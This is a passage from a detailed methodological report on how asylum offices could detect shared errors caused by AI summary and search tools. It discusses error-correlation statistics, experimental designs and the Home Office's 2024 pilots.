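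Another approach is to check whether people make the same mistake, as well as whether they are wrong on the same case. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two AI models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong option. On one leaderboard they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models picked wrong options at random. On a second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

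This statistic is useless for a bare grant or refusal, because two adjudicators who are both wrong about a claim must have reached the same result. It could work for the reasons they give. Suppose there are four possible grounds for a wrongful refusal. If adjudicators chose at random, two of them would give the same ground 25 per cent of the time. But if adjudicators working without an aid choose "not credible" in 70 per cent of wrongful refusals and each other ground in 10 per cent, their grounds will match 52 per cent of the time even with no common influence, so the office would need to use 52 per cent as its baseline. Some of the excess that Kim and colleagues found may also come from wrong options that would tempt any reader.

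Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured chance-adjusted agreement:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement comes from two independent deciders of the same accuracy. For yes-or-no decisions this is the same as an older measure called error consistency. The two adjudicators are both right or both wrong on 84 per cent of files, and independence predicts 68 per cent, so the result is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5 again. (It always equals the error correlation when the two error rates are equal.)

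The newer version can also use probabilities. If one adjudicator gives a claim a 51 per cent chance of being well founded and another gives it 49 per cent, they might decide it differently despite holding almost the same view. The measure treats them as agreeing about half the time, which is more informative than recording a complete disagreement.

| Statistic | In the example | Under independence | What the office needs |
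|---|---|---|---|
| Both-wrong rate | 12% | 4% | Two separate decisions on each file, and the right answers |
| Error correlation | 0.5 | 0 | The same |
| Chance-adjusted agreement | 0.5 | 0 | The same, with each adjudicator's stated probability if available |
| Observed joint failures divided by expected | 3 | 1 | A decision on each file from every adjudicator in the comparison, and the right answers |
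| Same mistake when both are wrong | Always, for a bare grant or refusal | Always | Recorded reasons, and the right answers |

### Allowing for hard files

All of these baselines treat every file as equally difficult. Suppose instead that half the files are hard, with each adjudicator erring on 35 per cent of them, and half are easy, with an error rate of 5 per cent. Each adjudicator still errs on 20 per cent overall. But even if they err independently on each kind of file, they will both be wrong on

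(0.5 × 0.35²) + (0.5 × 0.05²) = 6.25 per cent

The excess is now 5.75 percentage points instead of 8. A more extreme mixture removes it. If a third of the files have an error rate of 60 per cent and the rest have none, independent errors would make both adjudicators wrong on exactly 12 per cent of files.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed how much this matters with real data. They reanalysed the kind of leaderboard results that Kim and Goel had used, adding a standard model from educational testing:

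chance that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how much ability matters on that question. Φ converts the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues then measured the correlation that remained between models after subtracting these predictions. The AI models looked strongly correlated when every question was given the same difficulty, but the correlations became much smaller, and some slightly negative, when difficulty could vary.

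They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand what the baseline should be allowed to account for, and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

Toups and colleagues left difficulty out of their baseline because what is hard for one group of deciders may be easy for another. They found that difficulty could account for their results only if about a quarter of the examples were roughly three and a half times as error-prone as average. In a set of face photographs, all the systems failed more often on images that human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that the labellers found clear.

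Whether to adjust for the difficulty of the files depends on the question. A measure of harm to applicants needs no adjustment, because a woman whom two adjudicators wrongly refuse is harmed just as much if her file was hard. An office deciding whether to withdraw a tool has reason to adjust, because it needs to know whether people would have made the same mistakes without the tool.

### When everyone uses the same tool

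The difficulty of a file can't be observed directly. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and a second experiment shows how this can hide shared errors. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models hardly seemed correlated, because the questions they all got wrong looked hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions.

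They found the same with 40 closely related models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The models looked independent until the researchers added different kinds of model for comparison.

An office where everyone uses one tool resembles the OpenAI-only sample. Suppose the tool's summaries omit the decisive fact in a third of files, and each adjudicator errs on 60 per cent of those files and on none of the others. An analyst who estimates difficulty from these adjudicators' decisions will label that third as hard and predict that two adjudicators will both be wrong on 12 per cent of all files. The observed rate will also be 12 per cent, so the analyst will conclude that the adjudicators err independently.

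Suppose people who have never seen the summaries decide the same files and err on 20 per cent of both groups. The files weren't unusually hard, so the right baseline is 4 per cent, and the tool's users exceed it by 8 points. The estimate of difficulty has to come from people who work without the tool. An office could collect it most easily before introducing the tool, because afterwards it would have to ask some adjudicators to stop using the tool.

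Testing a more varied set of deciders can sometimes show whether they are independent. Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models on one of the two leaderboards were independent or too similar for the test to work. The other leaderboard had more varied developers, and its models clustered by family or developer in ways that subject skills didn't explain. Jo and colleagues concluded that at least some of that similarity was real.

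### Errors that run through a class of claims

Some tests don't need duplicate decisions. When a faulty search tool harms claims from one minority group, a reviewer can find the cluster of errors in ordinary files, each decided once by a single adjudicator.

Bommasani and colleagues have a version of their ratio for groups, which needs only each decider's error rate for each group. Suppose two offices each err on 65 per cent of claims from a minority that makes up a tenth of their caseload, and on 15 per cent of the rest. Their overall error rate is 20 per cent. Multiplying the two offices' rates within each group and averaging gives

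(0.1 × 0.65²) + (0.9 × 0.15²) = 6.25 per cent

Dividing 6.25 per cent by the 4 per cent baseline gives a ratio of about 1.6, which seems mild. Using only the worst-affected group gives 0.65² / 0.04, or about 10.6, so the average almost hides a severe problem in that group. The example with hard and easy files also gave 6.25 per cent, so we can't tell from the arithmetic whether the minority's claims are difficult or the tool misreads them.

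A clustering test checks whether chance could explain the number of errors in a group. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 600 decisions and find 90 errors. Sixty of the decisions concern one nationality, so an even distribution would put 9 errors there, but the reviewers find 18. An analyst can have a computer shuffle the 90 errors among the 600 decisions thousands of times and count how often that nationality gets 18 or more. This happens in about one in 750 shuffles.

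If an office tested 40 nationalities of this size, the chance that at least one would show such an excess by luck would be about 5 per cent. The office should therefore check a fresh sample for the nationality with the excess before drawing a conclusion. It should also shuffle errors only among decisions by the same adjudicator, in case one careless person handles most of that nationality's claims. It should test wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately, since a tool that increases one and reduces the other could leave the total unchanged.

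The same test works for claim types, such as religious conversion, and for versions of the tool, provided the office records which version each adjudicator used. A version that is better on average may not fix the errors that matter most here. Toups and colleagues followed commercial systems over three years. When one improved, only about 10 per cent of the improvement was on examples that the other two had also got wrong, although these made up 27 per cent of the possible improvements. One Amazon system corrected 78 such failures and introduced 78 new ones.

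They also found a class-wide pattern in medicine. Two AI models classified 656 photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, and biopsies provided the correct diagnoses. The models were both wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors had been independent for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest, a difference that a single figure for all patients would have hidden.

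These tests may miss errors that affect very small groups. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe how models trained on the same data can all fail a rare group missing from that data, while remaining accurate overall. If the group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random training sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. The reviewers' random sample of 600 decisions would have a 55 per cent chance of missing the group too. An office can reduce this risk by checking extra decisions about people in small groups.

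### Who supplies the right answers?

Every calculation so far has relied on an answer key that asylum offices don't have. A substitute key can make the estimate of shared errors too high or too low, depending on which files it has wrong. The table shows how the two adjudicators from the earlier example, who are each wrong on 20 per cent of files and both wrong on 12 per cent, score against three different keys.

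| Answer key | Measured error of each adjudicator | Measured both-wrong rate | Measured error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 20% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Wrong on a random 10% of files | 26% | 18% | 0.58 |
| Wrong on 10% of files, all of which both adjudicators also got wrong | 10% | 2% | 0.11 |

Random mistakes in the answer key inflate the measured rate of shared error, because two adjudicators who correctly agree about a file are both marked wrong when the key is wrong. Mistakes that the key shares with the adjudicators make shared error nearly disappear from the measurement.

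Shared errors can distort the results when researchers use one AI model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41.

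The most obvious answer key for whole decisions is the judgment of a panel of refugee lawyers and country experts. Its members should read the original file without any AI output and record their views separately before discussing them. They may still share errors with the adjudicators, because they have read the same country reports or learned the same mistaken assumptions about how a truthful person behaves. In the skin-lesion study, two board-certified dermatologists working without AI were both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and the excess was larger than for the two models. Biopsy results showed these shared errors, which an answer key based on the dermatologists' agreement would have missed. Where asylum experts remain divided, the office should report results under each answer, since the law may allow either decision.

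Checking facts against their sources answers narrower questions more reliably, such as whether a summary left out an arrest. Reviewers should list the important facts from the transcript before reading the summary, because a reviewer who starts from the summary will check the facts it contains and may never notice the one it left out. Checking against a source also can't correct errors in the source itself. In the Eritrean case, a tool that quoted the Danish report accurately would have passed, and adjudicators would still have wrongly refused people.

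Researchers can measure shared errors by creating tests with a known answer. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a clause from real contracts and asked people and AI models to work out what it had said. An asylum office could do the reverse by adding a decisive but invented fact to a test transcript, then checking which summaries omit it and which adjudicators miss it. This would measure attention to the file very well, but it wouldn't show whether adjudicators can predict persecution.

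Later evidence about a country can test that prediction, at least for whole groups. If reliable reports show that people returned in 2026 were imprisoned for belonging to a particular church, refusals based on the assumption that they would be safe look doubtful. But as with new evidence on appeal, this doesn't prove the adjudicators were wrong at the time. The newer reports also may not be independent if their writers relied on the government's earlier country note or an AI summary of it.

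These substitutes are more useful together if they are likely to fail for different reasons. A fact the reviewer finds in the transcript, a danger documented by observers in the area and a lawyer's opinion of the whole file could all be wrong, but a faulty summary is unlikely to have caused all three errors unless everyone had read it.

### Six models, five identical failures

Asking several AI models and accepting the answer they agree on would be much cheaper than assembling a panel. Arbel and Hoffman's larger experiment tests how reliable this is. Six models from different companies answered a four-option question about a missing clause in each of 119 contracts. Arbel and Hoffman knew what each clause said, so they could check the answers. The models were right 87 per cent of the time.

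All six models missed the same five contracts. If they had erred independently at their average rate, the expected number of contracts missed by all six would have been about 0.0005. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.54, so by the formula used earlier for adjudicators, the six were equivalent to about 1.6 independent opinions. Some of that correlation may come from contracts that are hard for any reader, as Jo and colleagues' work suggests, but this doesn't make the models' agreement more reliable.

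Agreement was still useful evidence. All six models chose the right answer on 87 contracts and the same wrong answer on two, so their unanimous answers were right about 98 per cent of the time. In a review done with a model's help, which they treat as suggestive, Arbel and Hoffman classified all five of the contracts that every model missed as reversing a usual commercial or legal rule. The models were right 94 per cent of the time when a clause followed the usual rule and 60 per cent when it departed from it.

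Repeating a question didn't help either. In a smaller experiment with three contracts, 84 runs produced the correct answer that a buyer had to pay for some surplus bottles. All 84 answers to a follow-up question about the price were wrong, and 81 gave the same wrong price, which was stated prominently elsewhere in the contract. Human readers did much better on the price question.

Agreement between more capable models may not be more trustworthy. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, although neither study adjusted for difficulty as Jo and colleagues did. In asylum cases, agreement between models would probably be least reliable for people whose situations are unusual, such as the first claimants from a newly targeted group.

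## Which study designs can show that the AI caused shared errors?

If two adjudicators are both wrong about a file, the same AI summary may have misled them, or they might have been wrong without it. To find out which, an office has to vary who sees the AI's output while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

### Switching the aid on and off, claim by claim

In the simplest experiment, each adjudicator has the aid for a random half of their claims. Because the same people work with and without it, differences in their leniency cancel out.

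*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first field experiment of this kind, in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw risk scores and a bail recommendation in randomly selected cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 hearings from the trial. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9 per cent where the judge did not, but the judge made about as many mistakes either way.

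Random assignment made it possible to compare the judge's mistakes with and without the score, even though nobody knows how defendants who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. The share of harmless defendants is about the same in both groups, so if the judge releases five more harmless people per hundred defendants with the score than without it, the judge must also be demanding bail from five fewer harmless people. Asylum offices can't use this method because they don't learn the right answer for the people they accept or for the people they refuse.

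An asylum office could still use the design to see whether adjudicators' grant rates are closer together with the aid, and whether reviewers find more errors in some class of claims when the aid is on. But the design can't show whether two people make the same mistake on the same file, because each file gets only one decision.

People also change as they get used to an aid. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 of which dealt with this. Suppose constant use would eventually make adjudicators 20 percentage points more likely to follow the AI. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing over-reliance, a long trial that shows the AI on half of all claims would measure only about 10 of those points. An adjudicator might also remember something from an AI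 country summary and use it on the next claim, where the aid is off. Both effects would make the aid look less influential than it is.

The design requires few extra resources because adjudicators are deciding real claims anyway. Withholding the aid from half of the adjudicators is easy to defend while nobody knows whether it helps, but it would be hard to defend showing it to the rest after signs of harm appeared.

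### The same files, with and without the aid

Duplicate adjudication can reveal joint errors. An office sends each file to four randomly chosen adjudicators, two with the aid and two without. It compares how often the two members of each pair disagree and, if it has an answer key, how often both are wrong. Both pairs decide the same files, so file difficulty can't explain a consistent difference between them.

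The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have duplicated real decisions, though not to test a decision aid. In 2014 they sent 170 papers to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Accepting the same share at random would have produced 35 per cent disagreement. The committees' disagreement fell to 16 per cent when the researchers counted near misses as agreement. An asylum office that duplicates decisions should therefore ask adjudicators to mark the close ones.

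The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the paper had a fatal flaw. This added 92 papers and raised the overall acceptance rate from 24.6 to 25.6 per cent. An asylum office could grant a claim if any of its adjudicators would. Taking part wouldn't hurt any applicant, but the office would make more wrongful grants. Applicants who knew they had extra chances might also behave differently. At the conference, authors were 45 per cent more likely to withdraw after seeing their reviews if their papers weren't in the experiment.

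Using closed files avoids conflicting decisions on live claims. The US Social Security Administration's *Bellmon Report* (1982) describes how two of the agency's units each re-decided 3,600 disability benefit cases without knowing the original result. The judges who first decided the cases had allowed 64 per cent of the claims, and the agency's Appeals Council, applying the same standards, allowed 48 per cent. These rates differ by 16 points, but the report's other figures imply that the judges and the Council disagreed on about 31 per cent of cases. The agency used the new decisions only for analysis. An asylum office that did the same would need to decide beforehand what to do about people it found it had wrongly refused, some of whom might be facing deportation.

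Closed files also leave out the meeting with the applicant. When the Social Security Administration removed everything about claimants' in-person appearances from a sample of files, other judges allowed 46 per cent of the claims, down from more than 60 per cent.

If an office has few adjudicators, each can decide the same file twice, once with the aid and once without. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, 61 readers did this with scans. The researchers divided the scans into six substudies of 60 examinations each, so nobody had to read them all. Medical studies often leave about a month between readings so that people forget the images. Adjudicators may remember a harrowing story for much longer, so it is safer to have different adjudicators decide the file with and without the aid.

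Duplicate work is expensive, but public agencies can do it. Ho, who also worked on the study of veterans' claims, helped run a trial with food safety inspectors around Seattle. For 16 weeks, half the staff spent one day a week inspecting with a randomly chosen colleague, and the two inspectors scored violations independently.

### Planting an omission

The right answer is easier to establish when researchers create the error themselves. They could write a mock file in which the claim depends on an arrest, then prepare one summary that mentions the arrest and another that omits it. They would then randomly assign adjudicators to receive the transcript alone, with the complete summary, or with the faulty one. If adjudicators with the faulty summary refused the claim much more often than those with the complete one, the omission would be the cause.

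Real AI summaries do leave out information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. They reported missing information more often than invented information, although they could report only the omissions they noticed.

The Social Security Administration tried something similar by removing evidence from real files. It first took out the material about claimants' appearances. When it also removed everything added since the last decision before the hearing, the share of claims that judges allowed fell from 46 to 31 per cent. Those judges could not recover the missing evidence, whereas an adjudicator with a faulty summary still has the transcript.

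Adjudicators may check the transcript more often when checking is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An office could therefore compare summaries that link each sentence to the transcript with summaries that don't.

A test is more realistic when it uses a real tool's errors instead of invented ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used ten cases in which an AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The nine readers didn't know how the researchers had chosen the cases, and they first saw five correct AI findings to build their trust. An asylum office could collect its AI tool's omissions from its own audits and build mock files around them.

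The experiment measures the effect of an omission, but the office needs an audit to find out how often real summaries contain one. In the earlier example, leaving out the arrest raised the wrongful refusal rate from 30 to 72 per cent. If 3 per cent of summaries in deserving claims had an omission that serious, the tool would cause about 1.3 extra wrongful refusals per hundred deserving claims (0.03 × 42).

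The office should plant errors only in mock files, never in live claims, so that no applicant is put at risk. It has to mislead its staff for a while, so it should explain the test afterwards and not use the results to discipline anyone. Long, believable transcripts take time to write. Adjudicators who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual, which would make the omission look less harmful than it is.

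### Two models on the same files

Suppose an office has two summary tools built on different AI models, A and B. It sends each of 900 files to four adjudicators, two with A and two with B. Each adjudicator is wrong on 20 per cent of files. Two adjudicators who used the same model are both wrong on 12 per cent of files, compared with 8 per cent for two who used different models.

The extra 4 points are specific to the model. A hard file is just as hard for a pair who share a model as for a pair who don't, so difficulty cancels out. Errors common to both models cancel out too, and therefore stay hidden. These figures could arise as follows:

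- Each model's summaries are misleading on 300 files, where 60 per cent of adjudicators err. Nobody errs on the other files.
- Both models are misleading on 200 of the same files, and each is misleading on another 100 by itself.
- Two adjudicators with the same model are both wrong on 0.6 × 0.6 × 300 = 108 files, or 12 per cent.
- Two adjudicators with different models can both be wrong only on the 200 files where both summaries mislead. This happens on 0.6 × 0.6 × 200 = 72 files, or 8 per cent.

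The results would look the same if those 200 files were hard and the summaries were faultless. Adding two adjudicators who work without the AI would help show whether the summaries or the difficulty of the files caused the shared errors.

In general, let a be the chance that an adjudicator using model A gets a particular file wrong, and b the chance for one using model B. Averaged over all files,

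extra joint error = average of (a² + b²) / 2 − average of ab = average of (a − b)² / 2

Anything that raises a and b equally on a file drops out of a − b.

This design is especially useful to asylum offices because they can calculate the extra joint error without an answer key. With yes-or-no decisions, sharing a model raises the chance that two people are both right and the chance that they are both wrong by the same amount. In the example, same-model pairs disagree on 16 per cent of files and different-model pairs on 24 per cent, so the extra joint error is half of that 8-point gap, or 4 points.

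However, this doesn't show whether either model makes adjudicators more accurate. Model A might be misleading them or correcting mistakes that Model B leaves in place. The office still needs to know the right answers to tell which is happening.

Kim and colleagues found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so comparing two such models would hide more of the shared error. Models from different companies can also make similar errors, as Spiro found with forecasts, so a small difference between same-model and different-model pairs doesn't rule out shared errors caused by the AI.

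The office should also report each model's results separately. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two AI agents repeatedly did a research task that human teams had also done. Analyses by one agent, Codex, typically shared 70 per cent of their choices, compared with about 45 per cent for the other agent and for the human teams. Averaging the two agents' results would have hidden this difference.

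Giving each model to a different group of people is better than having everyone try both. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection*, six radiologists read the same chest X-rays with two versions of a tool, one tuned to miss fewer abnormalities and the other to raise fewer false alarms. Each radiologist read every image four times, and the researchers didn't control for the effects of this repetition.

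Using a second model adds licence fees and security checks, and another company may have to handle confidential files. If the study uses closed files, though, no applicant's result depends on which model the adjudicator was given.

### Starting and stopping at different times

A staggered rollout tests the aid in adjudicators' ordinary work, including the months of habit and deadlines that short tests can't reproduce. The office draws lots to decide which teams get the aid in January, which in April and which in July. From January until July, teams with the aid can be compared with teams still without it. A new law or a coup abroad should affect both groups, so it is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

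Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version, the "stepped double wedge". Some people always have the aid, some never do, some start at different times, and others stop at different times. This design separates the effect of first using an aid from that of growing used to it. Suppose an aid reduces a new user's errors by 5 per hundred, but months of reliance add 8. The overall effect is 3 more errors per hundred, although someone evaluating the aid in the first week would have recommended it. The people who stop show whether using the aid has improved or weakened their own judgement.

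This version needs many people. In simulations in which over-reliance grew, it estimated the average effect better than claim-by-claim assignment only with more than about 175 decision-makers when habit had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when it had a weak one. Adjudicators who share an office may also discuss the aid. If they do, whole offices should start or stop using it together, which leaves fewer independent units to compare.

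A change of model version can serve the same purpose if offices record which version produced each output. Suppose errors about one minority jump in every office in the week a new version arrives, then fall when the old version returns. Few other causes would fit that pattern. If a new law takes effect in the same week, though, offices can't separate its effect from the new version's unless some teams keep the old version for a while.

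Britain can no longer stagger the introduction of its two tools, because both are already in general use. It could still pause them in different teams at different times, which would be easy to justify because little is known about their effect on errors. But each claim would still get only one decision, so the office would have to decide a small random sample of claims twice throughout the study to measure joint error.

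### Watching the appeals

Monitoring appeals involves no random assignment, but it covers live decisions year after year. For each successful appeal, the office records the class of claim, the version of the aid and the ground for success. The ground helps separate refusals that overlooked evidence from those that were reasonable until new evidence arrived. If appeals based on overlooked country evidence start to succeed more often for one minority after an update to the aid, the office should check what the aid has been leaving out.

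*Social Security Administration*, a review of how consistently the agency decides disability claims, describes a plan to collect the reasons for reversals and send managers monthly reports on problem areas, but the agency discontinued the pilot. The GAO later found that the agency had spent at least $11 million in one year on quality reviews of hearing decisions without evaluating whether the reviews worked. The agency had also cut back two of its five reviews to free staff for deciding claims.

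Appeals miss some errors, as described earlier, and are often too few to reveal a change. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in the share of appeals that succeed on a particular ground would take about 430 appeals before the change and 430 after it. Many small groups won't have that many appeals even over several years.

Testing adjudicators regularly might give a quicker warning. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, researchers tested chest X-ray readers ten times over three months, measuring how often each reader agreed with an AI on 18 images each time. Agreement could grow because adjudicators are learning or because they are becoming complacent, so an asylum office would need to include some AI outputs that it knew were wrong.

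Appeal records are much more informative when teams get the aid at different times. If reversals on one ground rise only in teams that have the aid, a change in the law or in the tribunal is unlikely to be the cause.

### How many adjudicators and files?

The sample sizes in this section give a study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

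Suppose the average grant rate is 40 per cent, adjudicators' true rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an aid halves the variance. The table shows how many adjudicators a study needs if it compares separate groups with and without the aid.

| Claims decided by each adjudicator | Adjudicators needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50 | 186 |
| 100 | 119 |
| 200 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 67 |

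TRAC's *Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts* included only judges with at least 100 decisions. With 100 decisions per adjudicator, a study here would need 119 adjudicators per group to detect a halving of the spread in grant rates. If the same people work with and without the aid, and their two observed grant rates have a correlation of 0.7, the study needs only about half as many people. Many asylum offices still have too few adjudicators for that.

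Duplicate adjudication needs far less data. If an aid cuts disagreement from 32 to 16 per cent, an office can detect this with about 110 files in each condition and one pair of adjudicators per file. For yes-or-no decisions, disagreement is twice the variance of decisions on the same file, so this cut also halves the variance.

Detecting a difference between both-wrong rates of 8 and 12 per cent takes more work:

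- With different files in each condition and one pair per file, the office needs about 880 files per condition, or 3,520 decisions.
- If the same files go to one pair with the aid and another without it, and all four people are wrong on 5 per cent of files, the office needs about 480 files, or 1,920 decisions.
- In the two-model design, with four adjudicators per file and errors distributed as in the example, about 140 files and 560 decisions are enough.

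The two-model design needs so few files because each set of four decisions provides two same-model pairs and four different-model pairs, so the effect of one careless adjudicator largely cancels out. All these file counts assume that decisions are independent once the file and the AI output are taken into account. If a few people decide hundreds of files each, the office will need more adjudicators and should use a statistical model that allows for differences between people as well as between files, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did with apartment prices.

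The next table compares the six designs.

| Design | What varies | What it can show | What it can't show | Main cost or ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid switched on by claim | Access to the aid, at random for each claim | Changes in grant rates, spread and class-wide errors | Joint errors on one file; the full effect of habit | Cheap, but applicants get different treatment |
| Same files with and without the aid | Which adjudicators get the aid, at random | Changes in disagreement and, with an answer key, in joint error | Errors that the answer key shares | Several decisions per file; conflicting results on live claims |
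| Planted omission | Which summary adjudicators get, at random | Whether an omission causes errors | How often real summaries omit such facts | Writing mock files; misleading staff for a while |
| Two models | Which model adjudicators use, at random | Joint error specific to a model, without an answer key | Errors common to both models; effects on accuracy | A second tool with access to confidential files |
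| Staggered rollout or version change | When teams start, stop or change version, ideally at random | Effects in ordinary work, including habit | Joint errors, without some duplicate files | Many teams and months of waiting |
| Appeals by ground and class | Nothing at random | Clusters of errors in live decisions | Errors nobody appeals; the cause of a cluster | Long delays; reviewers to record the grounds |

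### Reading the results

If an office has decided the same files with and without the aid and has a good answer key, it can compare the two conditions using the table below.

| | Both-wrong rate falls with the aid | Both-wrong rate rises with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Disagreement falls** | Better consistency: adjudicators agree more because they are right more often. | Homogenised error: adjudicators agree more, but they also make more of the same mistakes. |
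| **Disagreement rises** | Partial correction: the aid has probably corrected a common mistake for some adjudicators but not others. | Uneven harm: some adjudicators probably follow misleading output while others resist it. |

The two rates also determine how often the average adjudicator is wrong:

individual error rate = both-wrong rate + half the disagreement rate

When the disagreement rate and the both-wrong rate both fall, individual adjudicators must have become more accurate, and when both rise, less accurate. When the rates move in opposite directions, the office has to calculate the individual error rate, which is the both-wrong rate plus half the disagreement rate. For example, if disagreement falls from 32 to 20 per cent while the both-wrong rate rises from 4 to 8 per cent, individual error falls from 4 + 16 = 20 per cent to 8 + 10 = 18 per cent. This is homogenised error even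 though each adjudicator has improved slightly.

Duplicate adjudication with and without the aid, combined with mock files containing planted omissions, is the smallest set of designs that could reliably distinguish better consistency from shared errors. Duplicate adjudication provides both rates on real files, but it depends on an expert panel whose members may make the same mistakes as the adjudicators. The mock files have known answers, so they can expose errors the panel would also miss. An office can run both designs at once by mixing the mock files in with the real ones. If joint error rises, the office can then use the two-model design to see how much of it a different model might remove.

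## Do evaluations of AI tools in asylum offices answer the question?

The Home Office tested both of its AI tools in 2024, before giving them to all its adjudicators. It compared people who had a tool with people who didn't, and published a short note on the results. The pilots produced useful figures on how long the work took but very little evidence about mistakes.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested the summary tool in two eight-week trials in two decision-making units, and the search tool in one trial in two other units. It chose units that were available rather than representative of the whole service, and it reports no random assignment of people or claims.

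| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Adjudicators without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Claims logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Claims logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per claim | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Participants logged their own cases, so the times may be inaccurate. The search tool saved them about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The summary tool saved 23 minutes, or 32 per cent of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

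The time saved may also indicate how much adjudicators relied on the summary. Some said it refreshed their memory of a case, so they may have found what they needed in the transcript faster. They may also have skimmed the transcript, in which case a fact missing from the summary could easily be left out of the decision.

The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users of the summary tool and 10 users of the search tool. None of the 11 felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but they couldn't have reported the influence of an omission they hadn't noticed.

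The survey also provides limited evidence, because only 26 people answered it. Ministers and campaigners both quote its finding that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but that figure represents six people.

### No apparent effect on quality

Staff assessed quality by checking a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the Home Office's system for scoring casework. They upheld a similar share in both groups and attributed none of the failures to the summary tool. The Home Office concluded that the tools did not appear to make decisions better or worse.

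The published note doesn't give the size of the sample, but even a check of every claim would have been a weak test. Suppose 6 per cent of decisions were wrong without the summary tool, about the rate found in routine checks, and the tool doubled this to 12 per cent. With 334 claims in one group and 95 in the other, the Home Office would have had less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting the change.

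The scores are also unreliable. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026) calculated that 54 per cent of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office's figure was 62 per cent, and inspectors couldn't reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of the technical specialists who assess quality, and only 38 per cent of those checks on decisions had a satisfactory result.

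The biggest problem is that adjudicators never saw the summaries most likely to mislead them. Technical specialists read every summary first and removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. If the 334 logged claims were the ones left over, the specialists had removed about 33. Removing them was right, since real people's claims were at stake, but it meant that the pilot tested adjudicators only with summaries that specialists had already approved.

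The screening may also have made the comparison less fair. Long or confused transcripts probably produce more bad summaries, so removing the claims with bad summaries could have left the test group with easier ones. The 23 minutes doesn't include the time specialists spent screening.

### Too few claims to measure the spread

None of the Home Office's six evaluation questions was about consistency, and the pilots were far too small to answer one. Most participants logged about six claims or fewer. If the average grant rate is 40 per cent, chance alone gives grant rates over six claims a standard deviation of

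√(0.40 × 0.60 / 6) = 0.20

In the earlier example of 20 adjudicators, the true standard deviation was about 0.10. With six claims each, chance would account for roughly four-fifths of the variance in such a group.

The raw figures could even show a change in the wrong direction. The table assumes that the search tool halved the true variance in grant rates, and uses the average number of claims each group logged in the search pilot.

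| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per adjudicator | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| True variance | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Variance from chance | 0.034 | 0.044 |
| Expected variance of observed grant rates | 0.044 | 0.049 |

Adjudicators with the tool would seem to differ more from one another, but only because each had logged fewer claims. Subtracting the variance due to chance would correct this on average, but the estimate would still be too imprecise to be useful. With six claims per person, a study would need more than 3,000 adjudicators in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the variance had halved. Tuckett's staff turnover figures imply that the Home Office has roughly 2,000 adjudicators in total.

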